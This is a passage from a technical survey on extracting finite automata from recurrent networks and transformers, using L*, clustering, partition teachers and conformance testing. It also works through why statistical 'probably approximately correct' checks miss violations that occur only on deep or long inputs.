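2. Sort the vectors into $k$ clusters with the k-means algorithm, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres.
3. Count the transitions between clusters on each letter, and keep only the more frequent ones.
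4. Shrink the result to the smallest equivalent DFA.

If the network keeps a count, all counts beyond the largest centre belong to one cluster, because there are finitely many centres. Like the state "8 or more" in the previous section, this cluster needs two transitions on $d$, but the recipe drops the rarer one. If no sample word reached an unsafe count, no cluster is labelled "unsafe".

Both methods use only the vectors they visited, so the automaton can lack moves that other vectors in a block would make. Like the deterministic merge, it can also have runs that the network lacks. Neither method guarantees that the automaton has all of the network's runs, or that it has only those runs.

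Smaller blocks don't necessarily help. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* describes a network with three state units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first. Kolen started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step some gave A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network visits. A smaller ball only delays the split. Kolen's network is chaotic, and trained networks may behave better. Wang and colleagues found that the starting value of the hidden layer made very little difference to extraction, but they tested networks trained on the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages used as a standard benchmark. A counter can cause problems even without chaos, because its outermost block is infinite.

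*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a stricter rule, merging two prefixes only when their hidden vectors overlap. The automaton is complete once every transition leads to an existing state. If "overlap" means that the vectors are identical, the automaton is exact, because identical vectors produce the same outputs on any further input. This procedure never finishes if the network has a counter that never repeats a value while counting up.

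### Angluin's L*

The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns a DFA from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query, without using state vectors. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given word is in the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a DFA, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a word on which the DFA is wrong.

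The learner records the answers in a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns. Each entry shows whether the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. Prefixes with identical rows count as the same state. If adding one letter to a prefix produces a row that the table doesn't have yet, the learner adds that row. Once no new rows appear, the learner reads a DFA off the table and proposes it.

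With one type of bracket, the table looks like this after two counterexamples:

| Prefix | then nothing | then ) | then )) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no |
| ( | no | yes | no |
| (( | no | no | yes |
| ) | no | no | no |

The table starts with one column, which shows whether the prefix is balanced. The prefixes "(" and ")" have the same row, so the first DFA has two states. It correctly accepts "()", but it therefore also accepts "))", which is the first counterexample. The learner adds the column ")" and gets three states, for depth 0, depth 1 and "rejected". But "((" still has the same row as ")", because a single closing bracket balances neither, so the DFA rejects everything that starts with "((". The next counterexample is "(())", and the column "))" gives "((" its own state. The DFA is now correct to depth 2. Another counterexample makes it correct to depth 3, and so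 on.

If the language is regular, this process ends. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem to explain L* as collecting one representative from each group of indistinguishable prefixes. A regular language has finitely many such groups, and every counterexample exposes at least one that the learner had missed. The running time is polynomial in the size of the smallest correct DFA and the length of the longest counterexample (*Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time*, 2025).

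No DFA correctly recognizes a non-regular language. A perfect teacher can therefore find a counterexample to every DFA the learner proposes, and the learner keeps adding states and never stops. Extraction from a network that recognizes such a language returns an automaton only if the teacher is imperfect or someone interrupts the process.

A stack also makes extraction much slower. With two bracket types, there are $2^9 - 1 = 511$ stacks of height 8 or less. A given suffix can balance only one of them, so each non-empty stack needs its own column before the table distinguishes it from the reject state. If each counterexample contributes one column, as in the version of L* that Weiss and colleagues describe, a DFA that is correct to depth 8 takes at least 510 counterexamples, compared with eight for one bracket type. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers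 via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) finds the same exponential growth for a wider class of bounded-depth grammars, and avoids it by building transformers that process the grammar level by level.

### A network as the teacher

Running a trained network on a word answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder, and Weiss and colleagues answer them approximately, using a partition.

Their teacher starts with the whole state space as a single block. It explores the proposed DFA and the partition automaton in parallel, breadth first, looking for two kinds of conflict. If the network and the DFA classify a word differently, the word is a counterexample. If one block corresponds to two states of the DFA, either the DFA or the partition must be wrong. Because the DFA is minimal, it accepts some suffix from one of these states and rejects it from the other. The teacher appends this suffix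 to the words that led to the block and runs the network on the results. This produces either a counterexample or proof that the block is too coarse. If the block is too coarse, a support vector machine (a classifier that draws a boundary between sets of points) splits it in two. The teacher accepts the DFA when no conflicts remain.

Every counterexample from this teacher is real, because the network itself has classified the word. Every state of the final DFA therefore reflects an actual difference in the network's classifications. If the DFA has ten states, the network provably distinguishes ten prefixes, and no smaller DFA could match the network. The number of states is thus a lower bound on the network's complexity, but it does not account for behaviour that the search missed. Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that the network is equivalent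 to either.

### The bracket experiment of 2018

Weiss and colleagues tested this on a non-regular language, the set of words with balanced brackets "(" and ")", in which the letters a to z could appear anywhere. They trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers and 50 hidden units per cell, on about 44,600 words each. The balanced words had brackets nested up to 11 deep. The unbalanced words were made by applying a few random changes to balanced ones, and made up 43% of the GRU's training set and 36% of the LSTM's. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on their training words.

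The extraction had a time limit of 400 seconds per network. For comparison, the experimenters ran L* with a simpler teacher, which looked for counterexamples by sampling up to 1,000 random words of each length.

| | GRU, partition teacher | GRU, random teacher | LSTM, partition teacher | LSTM, random teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest depth reached | 8 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Agreement with the network on training words | 99.98% | 87.12% | 99.98% | 94.19% |

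The partition teacher's first counterexamples were "))", "(())" and "((()))", as in the worked example above. Weiss and colleagues report that every DFA represented balanced brackets up to some depth and that every counterexample raised that depth by one. Each counterexample took 1 to 14 seconds to find, and the times mostly grew with depth. The searches took less than a minute in total for each network. The LSTM's extraction ran out of time while L* was still processing the last counterexample.

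Random sampling did badly because balanced words are rare. The word "(((())))" is one of about 378 billion words of length 8 over this alphabet. On the LSTM, the random teacher took 231.5 seconds to find a 24-letter word of depth 3.

The second-to-last counterexample from the GRU didn't fit the pattern. It was an unbalanced word that the GRU accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on its training set. The random teacher found no such word. The next DFA was almost an automaton for brackets of bounded depth.

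The agreement figures don't show how shallow these automata are. The LSTM's automaton gets every balanced word deeper than 8 wrong, yet it disagreed with the network on only 0.02% of the training words, or about nine words. Balanced words of depth 9 to 11 must therefore have been very rare in the training set.

K-means did worse on the same networks. With up to 100 clusters, its best automata came close to recognizing balanced brackets nested to depth 3, but they missed more deeply nested words and accepted some unbalanced ones.

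### Why these automata look like truncations

The automata from the bracket experiment look like truncations because of how L* fills its table. The teacher returns the shortest available counterexample, which for brackets is a word one level deeper than the DFA can handle. A prefix deeper than that has the same row as a rejected word until the table contains a suffix long enough to close all its brackets, so the DFA rejects it.

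But "correct up to depth 8" is a claim about infinitely many words, because a word of depth 8 can have any length, and the extraction checked only finitely many. A network might handle every short word of depth 1 correctly and still make a mistake after a thousand repetitions of "()", for example because its count drifts slightly with each pair. The GRU's unbalanced word, which the search found by luck, shows that trained networks do depart from the intended language. The experiment establishes that the LSTM's automaton matches *balanced brackets* up to depth 8, but leaves open whether the LSTM itself does.

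Even a true truncation would be an under-approximation, so when "accept" means "allow", it would leave out some strings that the network allows. In other languages, the deeper prefixes go to whichever state has the same answers on the suffixes tried so far, which could be an accepting state.

### Stopping too early

The partition teacher can also accept a DFA long before it reaches a depth where the network's output changes. In the running example, the unsafe network emits "unsafe" at counts of 20 or more. L* tries the empty word, $u$ and $d$, finds all three safe, and proposes a DFA with one state that never outputs "unsafe". The teacher, with its single block, starts at count 0 and tries both letters. It reaches counts 1 and 0, which are both safe and in the same block, so it accepts the DFA without exploring any count above 1.

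Weiss and colleagues knew about this problem and took two precautions. They give the teacher one accepted and one rejected word to consider at every equivalence query, and they make the first split of the state space much finer than the later ones. The first precaution is of little use for a safety check, because the accepted word would have to be unsafe, and anyone who has such a word has already shown that the network is unsafe.

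Another of their examples shows how much the result can depend on the time limit. They trained an LSTM to accept words in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, each at least once, with letters scattered among them. The network scored 100% on 20,000 training words and 2,000 test words. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct DFA for this language. The teacher searched for another 85 seconds before finding "aca11", which the network accepts although it contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. By the end of the 400 seconds, the DFA had grown to 118 states and the teacher still hadn't accepted it. With a one-minute limit, the extraction would have returned the DFA for the intended language, and any property of that language would have passed.

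This also happens outside neural networks. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) presents a way to learn descriptions of software bugs, and reports that the teacher sometimes misses a counterexample and so accepts a model that is too small.

### Conformance testing

Conformance testing searches for counterexamples by going to states that the proposed DFA already has and exploring new paths from there. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Pill and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to find counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had accepted.

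*Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) reports results for networks that had learned the Tomita grammars with 100% accuracy on their training and validation words. On the third grammar, both the partition teacher and random sampling (with a statistical stopping rule, which the next section covers) returned the grammar's own five-state DFA. Conformance testing showed that this DFA did not match the network, and the automaton grew to 3,945 states within the 500-second limit. On the fifth grammar, the three methods returned 5, 32 and 4,953 states respectively. On the fourth, all three returned 4 states.

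So a network trained on a regular language may not behave like a small DFA, and a stronger search will often reveal this. But a search that finds no difference does not prove equivalence. Classical test suites prove equivalence if the tester knows an upper bound on the number of states in the system, but an infinite-state model has no such bound. Muškardin notes that learning may never halt in this case and recommends a second stopping rule, such as a maximum number of rounds or states.

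In practice, the stopping point is rather arbitrary. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, describe their winning entry in a competition on extracting simple models from networks. One of the networks seemed to have learned a context-free language, the class that pushdown automata recognise. A DFA with 200 states had an error rate of 0.12% on the hidden validation words, and one with 7,708 states had 0.075%. Almost forty times as many states removed only about three eighths of the errors. For three other networks that weren't regular, they stopped after 200, 1,500 and 500 rounds and got error rates of 0.014% or less. We can't tell from any of these rates whether the remaining errors include an unsafe word.

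### Transformers and state space models

L* works with any network that can classify words, but the partition teacher needs a state vector, and a transformer has no fixed-size state. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the activations just before the output layer in place of a state vector. They trained one-layer transformers on regular languages with words of length 32, then extracted Moore machines, which are DFAs that can give more than two answers.

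Adriaensen and Maene recovered the intended machine in all three runs for most of the languages. But L*, their extraction method, can return the intended machine even when the transformer hasn't learned the language. For parity (whether a word has an odd number of 1s), it returned the correct two-state automaton in two of the three runs. Yet the transformers had failed to generalise beyond the training length, and their accuracy on the last ten positions of 100-letter words averaged 46%, no better than guessing. A proof about the two-state automaton would be a proof about parity, which these transformers do not compute on long words. In the remaining run, the extraction timed out. Adriaensen and Maene describe this as typical when a transformer fails on longer words, because L* tends to build a large automaton until time runs out.

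Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, first approximate the transformer with a recurrent model, then run L* on that model to extract a DFA. They judge the DFA by how often it agrees with the transformer on a dataset. Both steps can introduce errors, and neither guarantees that the errors will be only wrongly accepted strings or only wrongly rejected ones.

Related methods extract probabilistic automata from language models. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) extends the Myhill–Nerode idea to probabilities and gives an algorithm that finds the right automaton whenever the language model is regular in the paper's sense. A model that counts without limit is not regular in this sense, so this guarantee does not cover it. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) applies this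 kind of learning to GPT-2 with restrictions on its output.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, then used k-means clustering to recover those states and the transitions between them. When the outputs made the hidden state easy to guess, the recovered transition probabilities had an average error of 0.114 (in KL divergence, where 0 is perfect), compared with 0.120 for an untrained transformer. A plausible transition diagram is therefore weak evidence that the network computes with those states. Training helped more in a harder setting, where the error was 0.221 for the trained transformer and 0.271 for the untrained one. In the hardest setting, the recovered transitions were no better than random.

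An exact translation is possible if the target doesn't have to be a DFA. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that every encoder-decoder transformer with floating-point arithmetic, minus its final softmax, has an automaton that matches it bit for bit. This automaton makes one transition per sub-layer, whereas a DFA makes one per letter, so the simple graph search that decides emptiness for a DFA doesn't apply to it directly.

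State space models are recurrent networks that update their state by multiplying it by a matrix. They have a state vector, so the partition teacher should work on them without changes, but there seem to be no published extractions from trained ones. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) instead constructs a state space model from a given DFA. It represents each state by a vector at right angles to all the others, and each letter by a matrix that maps every state's vector to its successor's. A model built this way behaves exactly like the DFA, which training does not guarantee.

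### The direction of error, method by method

For a network that counts without limit, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it guarantees | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal intervals, one vector per block | each transition is a real move of one vector | none guaranteed |
| K-means with frequent transitions | each transition occurred in the sample | none guaranteed |
| Merging only identical vectors | exact if it finishes | never finishes if the vectors never repeat |
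| L* with a perfect teacher | exact if it finishes | never finishes if the language is not regular |
| L* with a partition teacher | every counterexample is real, and the network needs at least this many states | none guaranteed |
| L* with conformance testing | the same, after a more thorough search | none guaranteed |
| L* on a recurrent imitation | a measured rate of agreement on a dataset | none guaranteed |
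| Bit-for-bit translation of a transformer | equal on every input | no error, but the result is not a DFA |

The safe variant of the running example never emits "unsafe". L* immediately proposes the correct one-state DFA for it, and the partition teacher accepts this DFA after examining counts 0 and 2. The teacher accepted the same DFA for the unsafe network after examining counts 0 and 1, and nothing in the two extractions shows which verdict is correct and which is false.

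## How much does a statistical guarantee say about deep inputs?

The partition teacher doesn't estimate how much a network may differ from the DFA the teacher has accepted. Weiss and colleagues left such a guarantee to future work. Testing the network on randomly drawn words can provide one by bounding how often the network violates the property on words drawn the same way. Deep words are rare in most such samples, so the bound can be very small even if the network violates the property on every deep word.

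### Approximately correct, with high probability

The sampler in Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, the journal version of their 2020 paper, builds a word letter by letter. Before each letter it stops with probability $p$, and otherwise it picks a letter at random. If all $k$ letters of the alphabet are equally likely, a word $w$ of length $n$ has probability

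$$\Pr(w) = p\,(1-p)^n / k^n,$$

and the average length is $1/p - 1$.

A language $L_1$ is $\varepsilon$-approximately correct with respect to $L_2$ if the probability that a random word is in $L_1$ but not in $L_2$, written $\Pr(L_1 \setminus L_2)$, is less than $\varepsilon$. For safety, $L_1$ is the network's language $L(N)$ and $L_2$ is the set of words outside the bad set $B$. The definition then requires $q < \varepsilon$, where $q = \Pr(L(N) \cap B)$ is the probability that a random word is a violation.

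The network's violation probability $q$ is unknown, but a tester can draw $m$ independent words and run the network on each. The network passes if none of the words produces a violation, which happens with probability $(1-q)^m$. If $q \ge \varepsilon$, this probability is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$, so $m = \ln(1/\gamma)/\varepsilon$ words are enough to make it at most $\gamma$. A network that passes is then said to be $\varepsilon$-approximately correct with probability at least $1-\gamma$. For $\varepsilon = \gamma = 0.0005$, the test takes 15,202 words.

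Here $\gamma$ is the chance that a network with $q \ge \varepsilon$ passes by luck. The chance that a network which has passed is unsafe is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common unsafe networks were before testing. The randomness comes entirely from the sampler, since the network always gives the same answer on the same word. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) contrasts this with ordinary statistical model checking, which samples a system that itself behaves randomly. The tester chooses the distribution of test inputs, so $\varepsilon$ predicts the failure rate in use only if the inputs in use follow a similar distribution.

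### Property-directed verification

Khmelnitsky and colleagues combine random testing with L*, which proposes DFAs based on the network's answers. Their procedure, property-directed verification, works as follows:

1. L* queries the network and proposes a DFA $H$.
2. A model checker searches $L(H)$ for a bad word. The bad set has a finite automaton too, so this search is exact.
3. If the search finds a bad word, the procedure runs the network on it. If the network accepts the word, the procedure reports a violation and stops. Otherwise $H$ was wrong about the word, and L* uses it to improve $H$.
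4. If $L(H)$ has no bad word, the procedure draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and $H$ rejects. Any such word goes back to L*. If there is none, the procedure reports "property satisfied" and stops.

A reported violation is certain, because the network itself has accepted the word. "Property satisfied" is a statistical verdict. To prove its guarantee, note that $H$ accepts no bad word at that point, so any bad word that the network accepts is one that $H$ rejects. Therefore

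$$L(N) \cap B \subseteq L(N) \setminus L(H), \qquad \Pr(L(N) \cap B) \le \Pr(L(N) \setminus L(H)) < \varepsilon,$$

where the last inequality comes from the random test and holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$. This is a weakened form of the over-approximation rule, because the test allows exceptions to the inclusion with a total probability below $\varepsilon$, and any of those exceptions could be bad.

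The proof has a gap, since it considers only the last random test. Step 4 may run many times, and each time a wrong $H$ has another chance to pass by luck. An older formula from Angluin's work closes the gap by making the $i$-th test larger:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\gamma} + i \ln 2\right).$$

The chance of a lucky pass in test $i$ is then at most $\gamma/2^i$, and these chances add up to at most $\gamma$. Khmelnitsky and colleagues used this formula in their experiments, though they present it as an optimisation. With their parameters, the first test uses 16,588 words.

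### Checking the sample-size formula

The printed algorithm has another formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality. If $\hat q$ is the fraction of violations among $m$ random words, then

$$\Pr(|\hat q - q| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\gamma$ gives $m = \ln(2/\gamma)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. The 2020 preprint by Khmelnitsky and colleagues swaps the two parameters, giving $\ln(2/\varepsilon)/(2\gamma^2)$. The journal version corrects the algorithm but still has the swapped formula in the proof. Some papers, such as *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (2025), use $\varepsilon$ for the error probability and $\gamma$ for the tolerance, so a similar-looking formula is correct there.

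The swap doesn't affect the main experiment, which set $\varepsilon = \gamma$. But with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, for example, the correct formula gives 1,844,440 words and the swapped one gives 1,521. A network with a violation probability of 0.001 would pass the shorter test 22% of the time, although the guarantee allows only 5%.

Even the correct Hoeffding formula requires far more words than a safety test needs. For $\varepsilon = \gamma = 0.0005$ it requires about 16.6 million, more than a thousand times the 15,202 from the simpler argument. Hoeffding's inequality is meant for estimating $q$ when it could be anything from 0 to 1, but a safety test passes only if there are no violations. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) advises against using the inequality even for estimation. To estimate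 a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 samples, while the exact Clopper–Pearson interval requires at most 9,701.

Other common methods use too few samples. The width of the textbook confidence interval depends on the variation in the sample, so it is zero if no violation appears. Budde and colleagues tried this kind of interval on a system with a large payoff that occurs once in 1,000 runs. With 500 runs, the nominal 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, which is roughly the chance of seeing the payoff at all.

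### The experiment on 30 networks

Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated random DFAs with up to 30 states and five letters, and trained an LSTM on each until it classified more than 95% of the training words correctly. For each network, they made up to five specifications by turning some of the DFA's rejecting states into accepting ones. The original DFA satisfies all of these specifications, so any violation is a learning error. This gave 30 networks and 138 specifications. They compared property-directed verification with two alternatives, random sampling alone and extracting a DFA before checking it, and limited each run to ten minutes.

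| | Sampling only | Extract, then check | Property-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications with a mistake found | 122 | 30 | 109 |
| Average time (seconds) | 92 | 444 | 21 |
| Average length of the counterexample | 111 | 7 | 11 |
| Average number of queries to the network | 286,063 | 3,701,916 | 28,318 |

Property-directed verification found nearly as many mistakes as sampling, with a tenth of the queries and much shorter counterexamples. Its final DFAs had 26 states on average, compared with 319 for extraction followed by checking.

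The 29 cases where it found nothing are more worrying. Sampling found mistakes in 122 specifications, so the network must have violated at least 13 of the 29. If the average time covers all 138 runs, they took about 2,900 seconds in total, so at most four could have reached the ten-minute timeout. In at least nine cases, then, the procedure reported "property satisfied" for a network that violated the property. This is compatible with the theorem, because those violations may each have had a probability below 0.0005.

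The 16 cases where sampling found nothing may still be unsafe. A complete test requires 16.6 million words, and all the sampling runs together made about 39 million queries, so at most two runs can have completed one. The others probably ran out of time, in which case they give no statistical guarantee.

The number of mistakes found also depended on the sampler. In a second comparison, with a 300-second limit, property-directed verification found 94 mistakes with the standard sampler, 109 with one that used the current DFA to generate words, and 30 with one that searched for words near the network's decision boundary. The DFA-based sampler's distribution changes whenever L* proposes a new DFA, so its $\varepsilon$ refers to the distribution used in the last test.

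A DFA can also help find longer violations. One counterexample was $abcee$, and the word $abce$ formed a loop in the extracted DFA. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested $(abce)^n e$ for every $n$ from 1 to 100, and all 100 words were violations. They automated this by inserting repeated loops into each counterexample, and declared a "faulty flow" if more than 20 of the 100 resulting words were violations. They found faulty flows for 81 of the 109 counterexamples. Each test covers only finitely many words, and a family can qualify even if most of its words are harmless. But the tests include words of several hundred letters, which the random sampler would almost never produce.

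In the running example, the one-state DFA for the unsafe network has a loop on $u$, and repeating it 20 times would give the witness $u^{20}$. But the faulty-flow search never repeats the loop, because it starts from a counterexample and there isn't one yet.

All the target languages in this experiment were regular, so the experiment shows how well the methods find learning mistakes, but not how they perform on a network that has to count.

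### Learning only the violations

In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020) use L* to learn the set of violations, $L(N) \cap B$, instead of the network's whole language. To answer a membership query, they check whether the network accepts the word and whether the word is bad. The set of bad words, $B$, doesn't have to be regular, since they only need a program that recognises its members.

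If L* returns a DFA that accepts some word, the network is certainly unsafe, because L* creates an accepting state only after a query has returned "yes" for some word, and that word is a violation. If L* returns an empty DFA that passes the random test, the violation probability is at most $\varepsilon$, with the usual confidence. If the empty DFA fails the test, the network is also certainly unsafe, because the word on which it fails is a violation.

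This approach suits networks that count, because the set of violations may be simple even when the network's language is not. In the safe variant of the running example, that set is empty. Mayr and colleagues saw a similar advantage with an LSTM trained on a model of a cruise controller. Of the seven DFAs they managed to extract from the whole network, five violated the property, but the network rejected every counterexample. Testing two million more random words for each of these DFAs revealed no real violation. Learning the violations directly gave an empty DFA every time, in less than a second.

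When L* returns an empty DFA, it has explored very little. Almost all the evidence comes from the random test, which used between 669 and 66,847 words for the cruise controller, depending on $\varepsilon$. On the unsafe counting network, L* would also begin with an empty DFA, and only a random word that ends at a count of 20 or more could correct it.

Mayr and colleagues also trained an LSTM on words of up to 20 letters with two types of bracket. It scored 99.6% on the validation words, and they then checked whether it accepted only balanced words. For each of three values of $\varepsilon$, one of five runs found a violation. The others passed or timed out, even though the network was unsafe. The researchers also tried to extract a DFA for the network's whole language, with a requested error of 0.00005. Those runs often ended before the DFA passed its random test, and the provable error bound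 averaged 0.16.

Two other cases show how much depends on the sampling distribution. A network that classified computer logs had no false positives on 33,600 test logs, meaning that it never labelled an abnormal log as normal, but random sequences of log messages exposed this kind of error within seconds. For a network that recognised a pattern in human DNA, the sampler drew strings of 50 letters, the same length as the real inputs, which avoids the problem of long words. No violation appeared in up to 105,967 samples, but these were random strings rather than the human DNA sequences that the network receives in use.

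### The tail of the distribution

With a stopping probability of $p = 0.1$, words average 9 letters, and a word has $n$ or more letters with probability $0.9^n$. For $n = 73$ this is about 0.00046. A network that violates the property on *every* word of 73 or more letters is therefore $\varepsilon$-approximately correct for $\varepsilon = 0.0005$.

This network would still fail the test nearly every time, because 16,588 random words include on average between seven and eight that are long enough to make it fail. It would pass about half the time if it failed only on words of 96 letters or more. With the 16.6 million words given by Hoeffding's formula, a thousand times as many, that threshold rises by only 66 letters, to 162.

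Depth is even harder to reach, because a word can be long and stay shallow. In the running example, suppose that $u$ and $d$ are equally likely and again $p = 0.1$. Let $h_k$ be the probability that the count reaches 20 before the word ends, starting from a count of $k$. Each of the two letters comes next with probability 0.45, so

$$h_k = 0.45\,h_{k+1} + 0.45\,h_{k-1} \quad (1 \le k \le 19), \qquad h_0 = 0.45\,h_1 + 0.45\,h_0, \qquad h_{20} = 1.$$

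The equation for $h_0$ gives $h_1 = \tfrac{11}{9} h_0$, and the others give $h_{k+1} = \tfrac{20}{9} h_k - h_{k-1}$. Applying these repeatedly gives $h_{20} \approx 7{,}018\,h_0$. Since $h_{20} = 1$, the probability of reaching 20 from the start, $h_0$, is about $1/7{,}018$, or 0.00014.

This number applies if the tester looks at the output after every letter. If the tester looks only at the end of the word, the count has to *finish* at 20 or more. Each additional level multiplies the probability of finishing at a given count by $\rho \approx 0.627$, the smaller solution of $\rho = 0.45 + 0.45\rho^2$. The probability of finishing at 20 or more is therefore $\rho^{20}$, or about 0.00009.

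Both numbers are well below 0.0005, so the unsafe network is $\varepsilon$-approximately correct. If property-directed verification starts with the empty DFA and tests 16,588 words, looking only at the final output, it will report "property satisfied" about 23% of the time. Moving the unsafe threshold higher makes this much worse:

| Unsafe at a count of | Violation probability, average length 9 | Violation probability, average length 99 |
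|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 0.00009 | 0.058 |
| 50 or more | $7 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.0008 |
| 100 or more | $5 \times 10^{-21}$ | $7 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Longer test words help a great deal at a count of 20, but at a count of 100 the network would still pass the 16,588-word test about 99% of the time, even with an average word length of 99.

More sophisticated statistical tests have the same limitation. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* develops a test of whether a model and a weighted automaton define the same distribution over infinitely many words, and calls a positive result a "certificate of abstraction". But if two distributions differ only on words too rare to appear in any realistic sample, a test based on samples can't tell them apart.

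### Sampling deeper words

Drawing deep words more often makes the unsafe behavior easier to detect. If the sampler picks $u$ 90% of the time, still with $p = 0.1$, the unsafe network ends at a count of 20 or more on 7.7% of words, so a few dozen samples will usually show that it is unsafe.

The guarantee then applies to the new distribution, in which other words have become rare. The word $d^{10}$, for example, is almost ten million times less likely than before, so a mistake on words with many $d$'s could go unnoticed. Mixing the two samplers solves this. If each word comes from the old or the new sampler with equal probability, a violation probability below $\varepsilon$ for the mixture implies one below $2\varepsilon$ for each sampler. Keeping the original guarantee for both therefore takes about twice as many samples.

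A stricter approach is to test each depth separately. Suppose we want a violation probability below 0.0005 at every depth from 1 to 100, with an overall error probability of 0.0005. Each depth gets an error probability of $0.0005/100$, so the total is

$$100 \cdot \frac{\ln(100/0.0005)}{0.0005} \approx 2.4 \text{ million words},$$

about 160 times as many as for one test. Many of these words are also longer, since a word of depth 100 has at least 100 letters. Even this test can miss a violation that occurs only in an unusual arrangement of letters at a given depth, and it gives no guarantee at depth 101.

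*Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) distinguishes two main classes of methods for simulating rare events like this. Importance sampling changes the distribution to make the event common, then corrects the estimate by weighting each sample. Splitting keeps the original distribution but divides the path to the event into stages. In the running example, the stages could be counts of 5, 10, 15 and 20. Whenever a word reaches a new stage, the simulator saves the network's state and starts many continuations from it. About 16% of words reach 5, and about 10% of continuations from each stage reach the next, so a few thousand simulations per stage are enough to estimate the probability of 0.00014.

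Splitting works well here because we know what the network counts. Its efficiency depends strongly on the choice of stages (*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, 2026). For brackets, the depth is visible in the input, but a trained network may keep a different count that the tester doesn't know about. In that case, stages based on bracket depth may not lead towards the violation. Exhaustive methods don't have trouble with rare events (*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, 2024), but the number of states they have to explore can become unmanageable.

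For nested inputs, da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, sample trees instead of words, which lets them test transformers and other models without access to their internal states. They compared extracted grammars on 2,000 random trees with a maximum depth of 8, so the comparison did not cover deeper nesting. They also record every badly nested word that the model accepts while the learner is running. One such word proves that the model doesn't follow the kind of grammar they are trying to extract. Finding none doesn't give a statistical bound, because the learner chose the words as it ran instead of drawing them from a fixed distribution.

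No sampling distribution removes the problem of depth entirely. The probabilities of all depths add up to 1, so for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a depth $D$ such that all deeper words have a total probability below $\varepsilon$. A network that is safe up to depth $D$ and unsafe on every deeper word is therefore $\varepsilon$-approximately correct. A different sampler can increase $D$, but $D$ is always finite. In the running example, an operator who holds down the "up" button for 20 steps produces $u^{20}$ every time, however rarely the sampler draws it.

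## How do trained networks behave at depths the automaton does not represent?

The networks in the running example have hand-written weights and count perfectly. Trained networks often count correctly far beyond the lengths they saw in training, but most eventually miscount. An automaton that stops at depth 8, like those from the bracket experiment, does not show where the errors begin or what the network does after that.

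### Counting to 256 in 2018

In their work on finite-precision networks, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with one layer of 10 units, to recognise $a^n b^n$ for $n$ up to 100. They trained another pair on $a^n b^n c^n$ for $n$ up to 50.

| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$ | correct to $n = 256$, then rejects $a^n b^n$ and accepts $a^n b^{n+1}$ | accepts $a^n b^{n+1}$ from $n = 39$ and $a^n b^{n+2}$ from $n = 98$; rejects $a^n b^n$ from $n = 199$ |
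| $a^n b^n c^n$ | correct to $n = 100$, then also accepts $a^n b^{n+1} c^n$; rejects $a^n b^n c^n$ from $n = 121$ | accepts $a^9 b^{10} c^{12}$; rejects $a^n b^n c^n$ from $n = 64$ |
| Accuracy on random test words | 100% and 98.6% | 87.0% and 86.9% |

The LSTM scored perfectly on $a^n b^n$ in a test where $n$ went up to about 200, but it began to fail at larger $n$.

The GRU's mistakes start inside its training range, although training aimed at 100% accuracy on held-out words. This may be because Weiss and colleagues drew the number of $a$'s and the number of $b$'s independently when they made the negative examples. If all values from 1 to 100 were equally likely, only about 1% of the negative examples had exactly one $b$ too many. The training and held-out sets therefore both contained few near misses.

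### Drift

The LSTM fails because its gates don't fully saturate, so its steps up and down are not exactly equal. Weiss and colleagues illustrate this with a cell that goes up by 0.99 on each $a$ and down by 0.98 on each $b$. After $a^n b^n$ the cell holds

$$0.99n - 0.98n = 0.01n$$

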